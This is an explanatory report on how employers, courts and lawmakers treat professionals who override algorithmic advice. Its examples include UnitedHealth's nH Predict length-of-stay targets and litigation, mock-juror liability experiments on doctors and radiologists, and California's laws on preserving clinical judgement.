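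That figure reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model that learns from their records will predict short stays for patients like them. Even if its predictions are right on average, many patients will need to stay longer than predicted.

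According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over nH Predict, case managers may approve more days but may not end coverage. If they cannot tell whether more care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician and makes the decision. NaviHealth has about 1,500 case managers for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors. Case managers also use nH Predict to help choose when to review each stay, so even by the company's account, the prediction affects when someone asks whether coverage should end.

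### The target in the internal documents

Documents that STAT obtained show that naviHealth gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and tightened it to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101 days between them. A staff presentation with monthly results shows that the case managers it covered met the target early in 2023 but missed it by the summer.

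The target left very little room to extend a stay, though it did not forbid extensions. If the average prediction is 17 days, a 1% margin allows 0.17 extra days per patient. A single five-day extension uses up the margin for about 29 patients, unless others leave early. Under the 3% target, it would have used up the margin for about 10. LeadingAge, a group representing nursing homes, described a patient whose stay nH Predict put at 13.2 days but who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Approving all 16 days would use up the 1% margin for about 94 patients.

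A case manager could also miss the target by bad luck. Suppose the predictions are right on average and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of, say, 8 days. A case manager who let 100 patients stay exactly as long as they needed would exceed the 1% limit about 42% of the time and the 3% limit about 26% of the time. A supervisor who treated every miss as poor work would often blame case managers for bad luck.

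The target discouraged only longer stays, because patients who left early helped a case manager meet it. The 2023 version included "short stays", which occur when patients choose to recover at home or soon return to hospital. A patient who became sicker and went back to hospital could therefore improve the case manager's figures. In the cost model, the target adds a penalty for overrides that lengthen a stay but not for those that shorten one.

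Training material reinforced the software's prediction. If a nursing home nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were told in one document to reply that the software had compared the patient with similar people nationwide, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said it wanted to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. The question is reasonable, since the nurse may have information that the software lacks, but the target gave case managers a reason to hope the answer would not justify a longer stay.

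Under a rule in other documents, until November 8, 2023, the staff who reviewed admission requests could not approve them for certain groups, including most permanent nursing-home residents, and had to send them to a physician. A current and a former employee said the physicians usually refused. NaviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its denial rates. It said these cases were complex enough to need a physician. Unlike this rule, the length-of-stay target left case managers the power to approve care but made it risky to use.

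### What former employees described

The evidence that naviHealth punished people for missing its length-of-stay target comes mainly from former employees. Three former case managers told STAT that they risked discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one of the three to give her name, said the company fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account suggests that the target contributed to her dismissal, but it does not show that the company would have fired her for long stays alone.

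Former employees described milder pressure too, such as managers questioning whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Lynch said a supervisor also told her that too many of her patients were filing appeals. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, so a case manager could exceed the target either by extending care or by recommending an end to care that the patient then appealed.

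Several of these employees thought the software itself was useful. They objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

Internal messages from 2021 support part of their account. Staff complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case. If the physician did skip the case managers' notes, any objections in them had little chance of correcting a bad prediction.

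STAT interviewed five former employees for one article and three for another, most of them anonymously, while naviHealth had a clinical workforce of about 2,300 in early 2026. People with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters, so these interviews cannot show how often naviHealth disciplined staff. The interviews are more credible about the target, because the documents confirm it.

### The company's reply

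UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that physicians make every decision to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. When STAT asked about the 1% target, a naviHealth spokesperson did not deny it but said it was one of several measures. The spokesperson also said that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed the target, and that they did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone on it alone. The disagreement is therefore about how much the target affected decisions.

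The target could affect coverage even if physicians apply Medicare's criteria conscientiously. A patient whose case manager approves more days keeps the care without a physician's ruling, but coverage may end if the case manager is worried about the target and refers the patient to a physician instead. In court, UnitedHealth Group argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers cannot deny care, but a target can also reduce coverage by discouraging approvals. Lynch and her former colleagues told STAT that most of their requests for extensions failed, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that case managers could approve more days themselves.

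In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a Wisconsin nursing home. Records show that a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, a naviHealth client that UnitedHealth did not own, stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This one case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so it is weak evidence about later practice, but it shows how a physician's review can use the prediction it is meant to check.

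There is a serious case for managing the length of nursing home stays. Nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep patients, even though patients risk infection there and mostly prefer to be at home. An insurer that never questioned a stay would pay for much unnecessary care. But a count of days does not show which days were necessary. An insurer could learn more by having independent clinicians check random samples of both extensions and terminations against Medicare's criteria.

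### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after less than three weeks, and his estate sued in November 2023 on behalf of a proposed class of members. The estate's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth let the algorithm nH Predict replace doctors' judgement and dismissed employees who deviated from it. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for the dismissals, so it is not independent evidence of them.

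In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The case will therefore not decide whether an employer may discipline people for overriding an algorithm.

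The case may still produce evidence about such discipline. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over performance evaluation, pay and discipline records going back to November 2017 for case managers and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

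As of early September 2026, the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether the allegations were true. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations. The court had just let the company add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from claiming they overpaid if a regulator approved the price. The defence matters because the plaintiffs say members paid too much for plans that promised human review.

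*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for asking the court to certify a class and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. But on September 1 the court told both sides to propose new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026), so a trial may come later.

Members of Humana's plans filed a similar suit in Kentucky in December 2023. McKnight's reports that Humana called the claims false and argued that patients must exhaust their appeals before suing. In August 2025 a judge let part of the case continue. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) explains that the claims largely concern whether the contract allows AI in the review process, rather than whether particular patients deserved benefits. The plaintiffs' request to certify a class was due by June 25, 2026, but an *Order* (2026) from the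 U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky shows that both sides asked to change the schedule.

### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knew its AI model, nH Predict, had a 90% error rate. They say they believe that patients or their representatives win more than 90% of appeals against denials, and infer from this that the model is inaccurate. The error rate does not come from a test of the model. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the figure was still circulating as if it were news in September 2026.

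We can learn little from appeals about the denials that nobody contests. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If UnitedHealth denied 100,000 claims, patients appealed 200 and won 180, then at least 180 denials were wrong, but the 99,800 that nobody appealed might all have been right or all wrong. Patients and families are probably more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, so the success rate among appeals may well exceed the error rate among all denials. We don't know by how much, because some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

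The complaint's 0.2% figure also comes from the wrong population. It is from a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act insurance plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare, and it is far too low for the decisions at issue here. STAT reports that Medicare Advantage members filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation services in 2022. If those were 0.2% of all terminations, insurers would have ended these services more than 113 million times that year, in a programme with about 31 million members.

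The true appeal rate is unclear, but the error rate would be very uncertain even if the appeal rate were much higher. The table assumes that patients win 90% of their appeals and that each win means the denial was wrong.

| Share of denials appealed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |

Even the share of denials that were wrong would not be the model's error rate. NH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, and an accurate estimate can still be a bad basis for ending payment. A denial may also be reversed because of medical records that the insurer did not have. A test of the model would also have to include patients whose coverage the insurer never tried to end.

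The court's March order cites stronger evidence from a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong, or how many the software caused, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and restrictions. Independent clinicians could estimate the share of denials that were wrong by reviewing a random sample that includes those nobody appealed.

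### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Medicare lets insurers use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but they may not end coverage on the prediction alone. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told STAT that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. Rules that took effect in January 2024 require insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of the specific individual" and bar them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. Insurers may apply their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must base those criteria on medical evidence.

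In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that the government could not let blanket rules replace it. Toby Edelman, a lawyer for Medicare patients, argues that performance goals tied to an algorithm violate this ruling. NaviHealth says its physicians' reviews meet the ruling's requirement.

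These rules govern the reasons for denying care, and a staff target is not such a reason. An auditor might find a physician's individual explanation in a patient's file and conclude that the insurer had complied, without learning that a case manager had referred the patient because of a target. The auditor would have to examine many patients' records together to detect the target's influence. If coverage ended on or just before the predicted date much more often after naviHealth tightened the target from 3% to 1%, and the patients were no healthier than before, the target had probably changed decisions.

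When insurers break the rules, CMS can fine them or stop them from enrolling new members. STAT reports that the fines are usually too small to matter to an insurer's finances and that CMS rarely suspends enrolment.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Evidence from other employers is mostly about restrictions and fear, and little of it shows actual punishment. In the National Nurses United survey, 31% of a subgroup of about 250 nurses said they could not override an AI system, a figure with a sampling error of about plus or minus 6 points. The answers also concern permission to override the system, not punishment for doing so. Some nurses who need permission may never have seen a colleague disciplined, while others may get a bad review for disagreeing even though they are formally free to do so.

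Hospitals' replies are similarly inconclusive. UC Davis disputed Melissa Beebe's fear of discipline. A hospital could support such a reply by publishing how many staff it had investigated after they overrode an algorithm, and what happened to them.

Starting in 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Automating Society* (2019), a report by the research group AlgorithmWatch, lists fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons, along with lack of time and a belief that the process was objective. Clerks may therefore have deferred to the software even if no supervisor punished them.

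There appears to be no representative figure for how often employers punish workers for overriding an algorithm. Employers may record a dismissal for overriding as poor performance, and cases like Lynch's have several causes. A low figure would not be reassuring anyway, because the threat of discipline may deter most overrides. For example, the threat might lead 950 of 1,000 professionals who doubt a recommendation to comply. If the employer then punished 5 of the 50 who overrode it, only 0.5% of the doubters would be punished, even though the threat had changed what 95% of them did.

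The records that UnitedHealth must produce could support a better answer, but only for naviHealth. An analyst could compare dismissals and poor evaluations between case managers who met the target and those who missed it, adjusting for caseload, late paperwork and how ill their patients were. The public might never see the result if the parties settle or the records stay confidential.

### Requirements to use AI at all

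Some employers penalise people for not using AI, which is different from penalising them for rejecting its output. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and would be part of their performance reviews. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who missed his deadline for signing up for AI coding tools without a good reason.

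An engineer at Coinbase could have satisfied that order by opening an account, trying the tool and discarding every line it wrote. The order therefore put no direct pressure on the engineer's judgement of the code. It could even improve that judgement, since regular use gives people more chances to learn where a tool fails. But someone may have a sound reason not to use AI for a particular task, such as a duty to keep a client's documents confidential, and a strict rule would penalise that decision too.

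A requirement to use AI starts to penalise overrides when the employer measures how much AI output people keep. In September 2025 Armstrong said that AI wrote about 40% of Coinbase's daily code and that he wanted the share above 50% by October. He also said that people must review and understand the code. The 50% target was for the whole company, but if managers set it for each engineer, every rejected suggestion would make it harder to meet. An engineer below 50% at the end of the month would then have a reason to keep code they doubted, much as a naviHealth case manager over the 1% limit had a reason not to approve another day of care.

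## Legal blame for following or rejecting AI advice

Employers are not the only ones who can penalise a professional for departing from an algorithm. If a patient comes to harm, a court may decide years later whether the doctor should have followed an AI's advice or rejected it. Courts have fined lawyers for filing invented citations, but they have decided few cases about doctors and AI. Guha and Mello, in a policy brief for Stanford University, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*

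### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and so caused an injury. Courts traditionally based this standard on what doctors customarily do, but some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. A bad result does not prove negligence, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

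In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether the doctor met the standard of care, after hearing experts hired by each side. Most claims settle before trial, but the likely verdict influences the settlement amount. German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts.

| | Patient unharmed | Patient harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor followed the AI** | No negligence claim, even if the doctor never checked the advice | Possible liability if a competent doctor would have seen that the advice was wrong |
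| **Doctor rejected the AI** | No negligence claim, even if the doctor had no good reason | Possible liability if a competent doctor would have acted on the advice |

Many careless decisions create no liability in negligence. A doctor who accepts a dangerous recommendation without reading it faces no claim if the patient recovers, and is not liable if the patient would have suffered the same injury anyway. A careful doctor whose patient dies may still have to defend a reasonable choice in court.

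Doctors seldom breach the standard of care merely by not using AI, because its use is not yet customary. If nearly every hospital came to use software that checks brain scans for bleeding, a doctor who ignored the software might have to explain why. A custom of consulting AI could become a custom of obeying it if doctors nearly always accept its advice. Jurors might then treat the AI's recommendation as the standard of care.

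Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* argue that current law discourages doctors from following unusual AI advice. If doctors are legally safest when they give standard care, the safest way to use AI is to confirm what they already planned to do. They would then lose the benefit of AI when its advice is better than their own plan. This argument assumes that jurors will blame a doctor more for following unusual AI advice than for rejecting it.

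### Mock jurors and treatment advice

The first experiment to test that assumption contradicted it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and gave each one of four versions of a story. A doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a dose five times as high. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient.

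Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning less risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples of US and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023–2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians stood in for court-appointed experts.

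| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI, standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Follows the AI, high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejects the AI, standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects the AI, high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both teams conclude that people give a doctor credit for following the AI and for giving standard care. A doctor is therefore safer accepting the AI's advice when it recommends standard care. If the AI recommends something unusual, rejecting the advice gives the doctor no clear legal protection.

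For either dose a doctor gave, Americans in 2020 rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other one. By 2023, the difference had shrunk to 0.42 points.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The smaller effect in 2023 does not yet support that prediction, but it isn't a fair test because few people would have thought of AI as a routine part of cancer care by then. The surveys also differed slightly in wording and recruitment.

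The German physicians seem to have cared less about the standard dose than the laypeople did. They rated the two doctors who followed the AI almost identically, though one had given five times the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues say the physicians' ratings still reflect both the standard dose and the AI's advice, but the statistical interaction this explanation predicts was not significant. With only 248 physicians in the analysis, a simple preference for following the AI would fit the results about as well.

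Participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, and they read a short story alone, without hearing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. In the 2023 study, even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a reasonable doctor could have made any of the four decisions. Both teams excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks. In the 2020 study, this left 761 people who had read about a doctor following the AI but only 595 who had read about a doctor rejecting it. The researchers report that the results held when they included everyone.

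### Mock jurors and missed findings

Radiologists face a simpler version of the problem, because software may mark the abnormality they miss. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. Some participants were told that an AI had flagged the abnormality, and others that the AI had also missed it.

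Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem. When it had, 72.9% sided with the patient in the missed-bleed case and 78.7% in the missed-cancer case. Participants also blamed radiologists more for missing something the AI had found than for missing it when no AI was used. AI could therefore leave radiologists legally worse off even if they read scans just as well as before.

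Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people may have unrealistically high expectations of AI. The experiment offers some support for this, because fewer participants sided against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate.

When a radiologist is sued for dismissing an AI alert, the jury hears about a case in which the alert was right. Knowing the software's error rate can make the dismissal look much more reasonable. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. It finds 90 of the bleeds but also flags 5% of the normal scans, or 495. About 85% of its 585 alerts are false, so a radiologist has to dismiss most of them to do the job properly.

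Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the way the radiologist used the AI also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

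The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice had two chances to see the bleed. Participants apparently gave that radiologist credit for the extra care. These results suggest that forming a first judgement without AI could also protect doctors in court, though busy departments may not have time for a second reading.

### Whether jurors punish disagreement itself

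All of these experiments involve an injured patient, and in the scan cases the radiologist who disagreed with the AI was clearly wrong. Tobia and colleagues likewise treat the rejected dose as the one the patient should have had. Participants judged a doctor who wrongly rejected the AI's advice more harshly than one who wrongly followed it, but they never rated a doctor who was right to reject it.

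In the experiment on reading scans twice, the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions, but participants were much more forgiving when the radiologist had formed an independent opinion first. This suggests that people do not simply punish disagreement. A further test would give mock jurors a case in which a doctor rightly rejects the AI's advice, the patient gets worse for an unrelated reason, and the family sues. If the jurors still blamed that doctor more than one who had agreed with the AI, they would be punishing disagreement itself.

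A doctor who is right to disagree with the AI is also protected, because an unharmed patient has no claim. Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on both how likely harm is and how likely a jury is to blame the doctor for it. Suppose jurors would blame a doctor in 40% of cases where following the AI led to harm, and in 70% of cases where rejecting it did.

| | Chance of harm | Chance of blame if harm occurs | Overall chance of blame |
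|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Reject it for a much safer treatment | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Reject it for a slightly safer treatment | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |

With these illustrative numbers, rejecting bad advice is legally safer for the doctor only if it reduces the chance of harm by more than about 43%. A smaller reduction would still benefit the patient, but the doctor would face more legal risk than by following the advice.

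### The stored output as evidence

AI advice can stay on record for years, whereas a colleague's spoken remark may leave no trace. Some hospitals permanently save the AI's findings on the images in their archives, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A lawyer for an injured patient could show the jury the marked scan and ask why the radiologist ignored the AI's finding.

Radiologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors have been shown an abnormality, it is hard to convince them that a specialist should be excused for missing it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A radiologist can normally reply that the abnormality was much harder to see before anyone knew where to look. An AI's mark weakens that reply because the software found the abnormality at the time, without information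 about what later happened to the patient.

The same record can also help the doctor. If the AI marked the scan normal, the doctor can use that as evidence that the abnormality was hard to see. If most of the scans the AI flagged that week were false alarms, the doctor can argue that dismissing another flag was reasonable. A patient's lawyer has no reason to mention the other scans, so the hospital has to keep them and the doctor's lawyer has to ask for them.

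A written reason should help too. *Augmentation or erosion?* endorses advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, without citing the recommendation itself as the reason. But a written reason can hurt a doctor if it turns out to be wrong. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), three of the ten physicians interviewed were unsure how AI would affect the ways they protect themselves from lawsuits. One of them worried about how documenting a response to the AI's recommendation might affect liability.

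Developers also influence this evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses how they can design both a system's medical recommendations and the record on which later liability depends. For instance, if software flagged every faint shadow on a scan, the record would show warnings about almost everything. The developer would look careful in court, while the radiologist would have to explain hundreds of dismissed warnings.

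### Defensive agreement

Bernstein worries that radiologists who use AI will practice defensive medicine, ordering needless follow-up scans mainly to avoid being sued. Such scans raise costs and make patients anxious. Michael Bruno, a radiologist who worked on the experiment about reading scans twice, warned that liability risk could hold back both the development of medical AI and the quality of care (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026).

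The model for employers' procedures also applies to legal blame. A radiologist who wrongly accepts an AI's flag orders an unnecessary scan, which hardly anyone sues over, while wrongly rejecting a flag means missing a cancer. If missing a cancer brings 75 times as much blame as ordering an unnecessary scan, a radiologist guided only by legal risk would dismiss a flag only when about 99% sure that it was false.

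Disagreeing with the AI is sometimes the legally safer choice, though. When the AI calls a scan normal but the radiologist suspects cancer, ordering another test is safer, because a radiologist who misses a cancer can still be blamed, though less so, if the AI missed it too. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make radiologists more likely to agree with the AI when it flags a scan than when it calls one normal. A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate could miss this, since fewer overrides of flagged scans might be offset by more overrides of normal results.

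Theoretical papers disagree about how liability is likely to affect doctors' use of AI. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that it gives doctors a reason to always follow an opaque AI's advice, however accurate the AI is. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a US anti-discrimination rule under which doctors may be liable for relying on a tool that works worse for a disadvantaged group. In this model, liability leads doctors to consult the tool less often for those patients, who may then lose a benefit that others receive. When doctors do consult the tool, they still follow its advice.

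Some doctors fear being blamed whether they reject AI advice or follow it. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of contradicting software that flags a patient as suicidal. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". All ten physicians in the 2025 interviews worried that accepting a diagnosis uncritically could be negligent.

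No study appears to have measured how often doctors accept AI advice because they fear a lawsuit. The closest evidence is Albright's study of bail judges. Recommendations for leniency may have protected those judges from criticism. Researchers could look for a similar effect among radiologists at a hospital that starts permanently saving the AI's flags. If radiologists then dismissed fewer flags, and the extra follow-up scans rarely found anything, the radiologists would probably be agreeing with the AI to protect themselves.

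### Blaming the person who failed to override

An injured patient may also sue the hospital or the company that made the AI. Either might argue that the doctor or nurse should have overridden the bad advice. The strongest form of this defence is that the clinician's failure was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the defendant of responsibility for the injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses a bill to ban this defence, but the governor later vetoed the bill. California law already prevents companies that develop or use an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

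The defence can remove a defendant's liability altogether. Suppose a patient's damages are $1 million, and a jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the doctor 40%. The developer pays $600,000 if the jury divides the damages by fault, but nothing if the doctor's failure counts as a superseding cause.

A related argument succeeded in Alabama, where the software developer HeartWise escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). In 2015 Joshua Sampson visited a clinic that used HeartWise's system for detecting heart problems. He later died, and his estate sued the company, the clinic and two doctors (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, Supreme Court of Alabama, 2023). The software labelled each test result normal or abnormal, and a HeartWise witness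 testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. The company left clinical judgement to the clinic's staff, according to extracts from the case on FindLaw. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, likewise describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable when a clinician makes the final decision.

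There are reasonable arguments for this approach. The doctor has examined the patient and may have information that the software lacks. A doctor who expects to be held responsible for the decision also has a reason to check the advice. If developers had to pay whenever a professional ignored an obvious mistake in the advice, they might raise their prices or withdraw tools that do more good than harm.

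But courts usually ask whether a later failure was foreseeable, and a professional's failure to notice an AI's error is highly foreseeable. In experiments, trained physicians and experienced radiologists often accepted wrong AI advice, so a developer that relies on human review to make its product safe should expect that review to fail sometimes. If developers could escape liability just by leaving the final decision to a doctor, they would also have less reason to fix errors that only they can fix.

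The defence is weaker still when the professional could not realistically have overridden the AI. The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, gives the example of a doctor who has no way to verify a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. If a hospital punishes overrides or requires permission for them, and then blames staff for following bad advice, it is blaming them for a failure it encouraged. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

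Dividing the damages by fault seems fairer than letting one party's mistake excuse everyone else's. A jury can blame a doctor for ignoring an obvious error and also blame the company whose AI made it and the hospital that gave the doctor two minutes to find it. But juries may still assign doctors too large a share if they overestimate how much control doctors have.

### Who professional bodies say should answer

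The AMA's October 2026 framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These contract terms can make one party cover another's legal costs, so a hospital could end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

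In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It also says organisations that require a particular AI product should be held responsible for the harmful errors that result. In interviews for *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, some doctors in India and Singapore similarly said the hospital should share responsibility if it makes the AI mandatory. Others thought the physician would remain liable whatever system the hospital used.

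Radiologists are divided over who should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to take responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The AMA has an obvious interest in reducing doctors' liability, but it has a point about mandatory tools, since a doctor who cannot refuse to use a product has little control over the risk. But the proposed shield could make disagreement riskier by comparison. It would protect a doctor who followed a faulty recommendation in good faith but might not protect one who rejected a sound recommendation in equally good faith, because the AI product would not have caused that injury. Mock jurors already tend to judge the doctor who rejected sound advice more harshly. Lawmakers could avoid widening the gap by giving both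 doctors the same protection if they had checked the advice with reasonable care.

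## Laws that protect the right to override

Even if courts treated professionals fairly, employers could still punish them for overriding an AI. A nurse who doubts an AI's alert needs the authority to override it, a ban on punishing her for doing so, and a way to get any punishment reversed. Lawmakers can grant one of these without the others. If she has only the authority, her employer can fire her for using it. If the law bans retaliation but nobody enforces the ban, she may stay out of work even though the firing was illegal.

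On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, which requires healthcare organisations to preserve clinicians' judgement, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from punishing care workers for overriding AI. He also signed SB 947, which limits the use of software to discipline employees. The table compares these measures with a bill in Congress and the EU's AI Act.

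| Measure | Whom it covers | Authority to override | Ban on punishing an override | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 (signed) | Licensed health professionals | Yes, in general terms | No | Mainly licensing boards |
| California AB 2575 (vetoed) | Workers providing direct patient care | Yes, as state policy | Yes, if the override was the sole reason | Labor Commissioner |
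| California SB 947 (signed) | Employees | No | No | State authorities |
| US Right to Override Act (not passed) | Health professionals | Yes | Yes | Courts, through private lawsuits |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet in application) | People who oversee high-risk AI | Yes | No | National authorities |

### California's duty to preserve judgement

AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI system informs a patient's care, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The law also bars them from letting AI independently perform a clinical function legally reserved for licensed people, or using AI to direct unlicensed staff to perform one. Appointment reminders and similar messages are exempt. On California's usual timetable,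 the law will take effect on January 1, 2027.

The Governor of California announced the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". But the duty does not mention overrides, and it is unclear which workplace rules would breach it. A hospital would struggle to defend an order that nurses obey every sepsis alert, but if it only required them to phone a physician before overriding one, it could argue that they remain free to disagree and that the call is a sensible precaution. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on how long physicians take to answer.

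The law is also weak on enforcement. It places the duty on organisations, but the enforcers it names mostly regulate individuals. Physicians who violate it answer to the state's medical boards. A licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, but a hospital does not do this by threatening to discipline a nurse. The boards keep their other powers, but the law gives the nurse no new way to complain about her employer or recover lost pay. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the bill's July version, estimates that enforcement costs will be minor unless the board goes to court.

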